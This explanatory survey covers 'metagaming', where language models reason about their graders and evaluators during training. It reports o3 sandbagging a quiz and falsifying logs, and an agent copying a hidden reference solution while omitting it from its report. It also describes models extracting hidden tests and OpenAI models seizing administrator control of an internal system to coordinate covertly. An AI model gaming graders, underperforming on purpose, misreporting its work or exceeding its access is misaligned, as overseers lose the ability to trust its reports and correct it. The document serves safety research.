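"Metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where a player may use knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character should do. In a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. The model's guesses can be wrong, and it may be unable to tell whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use.

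When frontier models are trained, the numerical reward normally stays out of the model's context. But developers publish little about individual training tasks, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model could run the grader's tests or read its marking scheme.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

In scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, remarks about being in an alignment evaluation appeared in 2.0 percent of the early checkpoint's samples and 20.6 percent of the late one's, although OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tasks. This increase, the headline figure from the run, covers only one part of metagaming. On hard engineering tasks such remarks stayed at zero, but a monitor that read the model's reasoning detected an increase in metagaming overall there too.

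The 20.6 percent therefore measures how often the model claimed to recognise one kind of test after training on other kinds of task, not a share of training episodes. The increase on engineering tasks is better evidence about training itself, because those tasks are probably more like the ones the model trained on.

The late checkpoint's guesses about its graders were often detailed. In one scenario, the model had to fill in a survey that would decide which powers it got, then send a copy to a safety board that rejected power-seeking answers. It considered which answers would "maximize final reward" and added that "we only care about grade for this conversation". In another scenario, it had to log measurements that exceeded a limit, and it speculated that a language model might score how believable its log was, or that the training environment might look for certain keywords. Given an impossible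 coding task, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

The model also developed its own vocabulary. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in the run but later became more common, and they increasingly referred to something outside the scenario that was judging the model. In the five scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied most closely, the model mentioned Redwood Research more often than OpenAI. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed its evaluation to other organisations such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not really be mistaken about who is evaluating it, because it seems to use the name for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. The model could not have learned the name of a research group from a hidden score, so this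 part of its reasoning must have come from text.

In the measurement scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. The model also became no better at telling real transcripts from tests when researchers asked it to, which suggests that training made it think about being tested more often without improving its ability to recognise a test.

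Another comparison used two versions of a quiz, both of which told the model that it was being evaluated. In the first, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, so it had a possible reason to do badly on purpose. In the second, a score below the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, whereas a general habit of mentioning evaluations should have increased in both.

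These scenarios are poor examples of a well-hidden grader because the model gets a lot of information about how it will be judged. The quiz prompt includes the threshold, and in the survey scenario the model learns that a board will review its answers. The engineering tasks may be better examples, but they are internal OpenAI datasets, so outsiders cannot check which tests the model could run.

More reasoning about graders did not clearly make the model behave worse. In the survey scenario, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across all the training environments during this stretch. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can think about its overseers and then ignore or defy them, and that what it writes often does not match what it ends up doing.

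### Disagreement over what the transcripts mean

Many early readers concluded that the model sought reward on the current episode, which would be less worrying than a hidden long-term aim. One researcher familiar with the model replied that nobody could tell what kind of model it was. The usual way to distinguish these motives is an honesty test, but whenever a question touched on reward, the model reasoned at length about what the questioner wanted it to believe, so the result could support almost any interpretation.

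A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* says the model often convinced itself that a misaligned action was what its developers actually wanted. The commenter suggests this might explain why the model did not adopt a villainous persona. If so, it misbehaved while still trying to be the kind of assistant it thought its developers wanted. The comment also mentions a scenario with about 100 variants, of which only one, where the user asked for a convincing phishing email, led to extensive reasoning about graders.

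*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* gives a more sceptical reading of the published transcripts. Its main example is a question from a dataset that tests how well models understand their own situation. The model, o3, had to say whether the question was part of a process that developers use to oversee it, and answered incorrectly. A model can therefore mention graders often and still have a poor understanding of who is watching it and why.

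### What safety training changed

OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, and the results varied by scenario. On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent of samples. In the measurement scenario, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misaligned actions such as falsifying the log fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In the quiz where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

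The improvement in the measurement scenario has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to reason about its graders without writing that reasoning down. A model that already predicts what its graders will reward could get through safety training by changing that prediction. OpenAI was still working on ways to distinguish these explanations when it published the figures.

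Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT turns. These rates include only reasoning that the models wrote down. OpenAI has also seen metagaming increase in more recent training runs, and when it gave safety-trained models further capabilities training.

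### Grader awareness in Claude's training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety and capabilities report released with the model, describes the same kind of reasoning in reinforcement learning episodes with much less to prompt it. Nothing in these episodes explicitly told the model that anyone would grade it, and most involved using ordinary software through a graphical interface.

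In one example, an early snapshot of the model had to schedule a promotional post for a shop. It asked itself what "the grader" might check, and listed the discount code, the web address and the absence of hashtags in the body. In another, it had two equally good ways to define a filter in a web analytics tool and chose the more readable one with the grader in mind. In a third, the user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the problem.

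These episodes come closer than the o3 scenarios to meeting the conditions for an unobserved reward, but they still contained clues. The model was working on a bare computer with only one usable application, and the instructions were unusually detailed. In the third episode, the user's message ended with a list of what the finished work should look like. This was close to a marking scheme, so the model could guess what would be checked without seeing a score.

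Anthropic considers these cases concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. The company found no clear instances of similarly overt reasoning in the final model, which also misbehaved less overall than its predecessors.

The researchers then looked for awareness of graders that the model did not write down. They used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity at a single token into a short English description. They sampled tens of thousands of episodes from throughout reinforcement learning and applied the autoencoder to fifty random tokens of the model's output in each. They then used a Claude-based classifier to check whether each description concerned a grader or a marking scheme. In about 5 percent of episodes, at least one description concerned grading even though neither the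 prompt nor the model's own text mentioned it.

That figure excludes episodes in which the prompt or the model openly mentioned grading, so awareness of graders in general must have been more common. The sampling could also miss brief thoughts. If a model represents a grader at a fraction $f$ of its tokens, the chance that at least one of fifty random tokens catches it is roughly

$$1 - (1 - f)^{50}$$

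This is about 39 percent for a thought present at 1 percent of tokens, and about 5 percent for one present at 0.1 percent.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If the tool and classifier together wrongly detected a grader at one token in a thousand, they would flag about 5 percent of episodes even if the model never thought about graders. Earlier experiments gave Anthropic some confidence that the tool was not simply inventing these thoughts, but Anthropic does not trust the exact rates. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a broader concern about the card, that most of the evaluators belong to the same model family as the model under study and may share its assumptions.

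A second classifier flagged 0.5 percent of all sampled episodes as cases of the model adapting its behaviour to game the grader. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, and Anthropic thinks many of them may be fairly harmless.

### When awareness affects behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a more detailed study of coding tasks in training. The researchers studied a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one. They sorted the tasks by how likely the model was to exploit a language-model grader. The model showed awareness of the grader more often in the high-risk tasks, and it tried to satisfy the grader in exploitative ways almost exclusively in those tasks. Linear probes, a separate method for detecting a concept in a model's internal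 activity, supported the finding.

Christiano's argument predicts this, since reasoning about a grader increases reward most where the grader can be fooled. The two groups of tasks also differed in their prompts and goals, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. In both groups, most of the awareness was passive, meaning the model represented that a grader existed but showed no sign of acting on it.

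To test whether awareness of graders affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic steered the model's internal activity away from it. The model then communicated differently in the coding tasks. Anthropic describes the learned behaviours as mostly superficial habits of communication and has no reason to think they seriously harmed the model's alignment. Awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled deployment.

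In one episode, keeping the reward out of a coding agent's context protected very little, because the context still included the answer. The agent was working in a repository whose version history contained the finished reference solution, and nothing forbade it to look. It recognised that the task was graded, copied details from the solution and justified this as good engineering. Its final report mentioned neither the solution nor the history.

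Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a related mistake in the training tasks. Some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and similar reward hacking spread to environments it had not trained on. The model could have learned this behavior as a habit, without reasoning about a grader. Anthropic removed the affected environments from later runs.

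Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, wrote about graders more often in agentic coding tasks than in alignment tasks during training. It also successfully cheated at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model, so a developer cannot estimate how much a model cheats from how often it mentions graders. Those mentions may also become a less reliable measure, because Mythos 5.1 controls the content of its reasoning better than most earlier models. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor.

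### Loose wording, imitation or an aim

Turner's four readings of a sentence about reward apply to all of these transcripts. Loose wording could explain the analytics example, where "the grader" might mean any reader who prefers clear work. It explains o3's transcripts less well, because the late checkpoint also searched its environment for a grader more often, and loose wording would not give it a reason to do that.

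Imitation of text about AI probably explains some of the vocabulary, including the references to Redwood. OpenAI looked for signs that o3 was playing a malicious AI and found none, which counts against that kind of imitation. But o3 could still have been imitating an AI that knows it is being tested, a common character in research papers and online discussions.

The evidence doesn't show whether these models seek high scores as a means or as a final aim. The steering results for Claude suggest that thoughts about a grader can influence what a model does, but a model would adapt to its grader in the same way with either motive.

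The larger gap is that nobody has trained a frontier model without text about reward, or a matched pair in which only one model receives its scores as input. The observations show that models come to reason about graders even when no score appears in their context, but not whether Opus 4.8 would have thought about graders in more than 5 percent of episodes if it had received its scores, or in fewer if it had been trained on less text about AI.

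### Models that find what developers hid

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, surveys reward hacking more broadly. Most of its cases come from evaluations of finished models, not training, and in many the model could access the tests or the answers. They are therefore evidence about cheating in general more than about training with a well-hidden reward.

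Some habits that training rewards involve no reasoning about graders. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which scored answers that mentioned such creatures higher than similar answers that didn't. A model could acquire this habit without seeing a score or inferring what the reward model rewarded.

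Other cases look more deliberate. In one benchmark, the models' reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72 percent of cheating episodes, and the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In a 2025 METR test, the model cheated in 80 percent of attempts, whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat." It cheated in 95 percent of attempts when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. A model that had merely misunderstood what the user wanted should have cheated less after these requests.

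The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Two of the studies in the survey found that they generally do, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Claude in the other. A third study found the opposite. Better models may have less need to cheat on tasks they can solve honestly, but be better at finding exploits when they get stuck.

Højmark and colleagues list the GPT-5.6 preview's system card and METR's evaluation of the model among recent reports of models reasoning about graders without special prompting. According to Rogero, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and that on another task it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, so METR did not treat its results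 on those tasks as a robust measure of its abilities.

The model found the tests that METR had hidden. With their contents, it could correct its work against them much as it could have with a visible score. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar on a benchmark of difficult web searches. In two runs it identified the benchmark and decoded the answer key, and in sixteen others it tried and failed.

The same thing can happen during training. In 2026, OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages and coordinate, and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. A channel like this could carry a score or the contents of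 a hidden test from one episode to another, even if the developers kept both out of every prompt.
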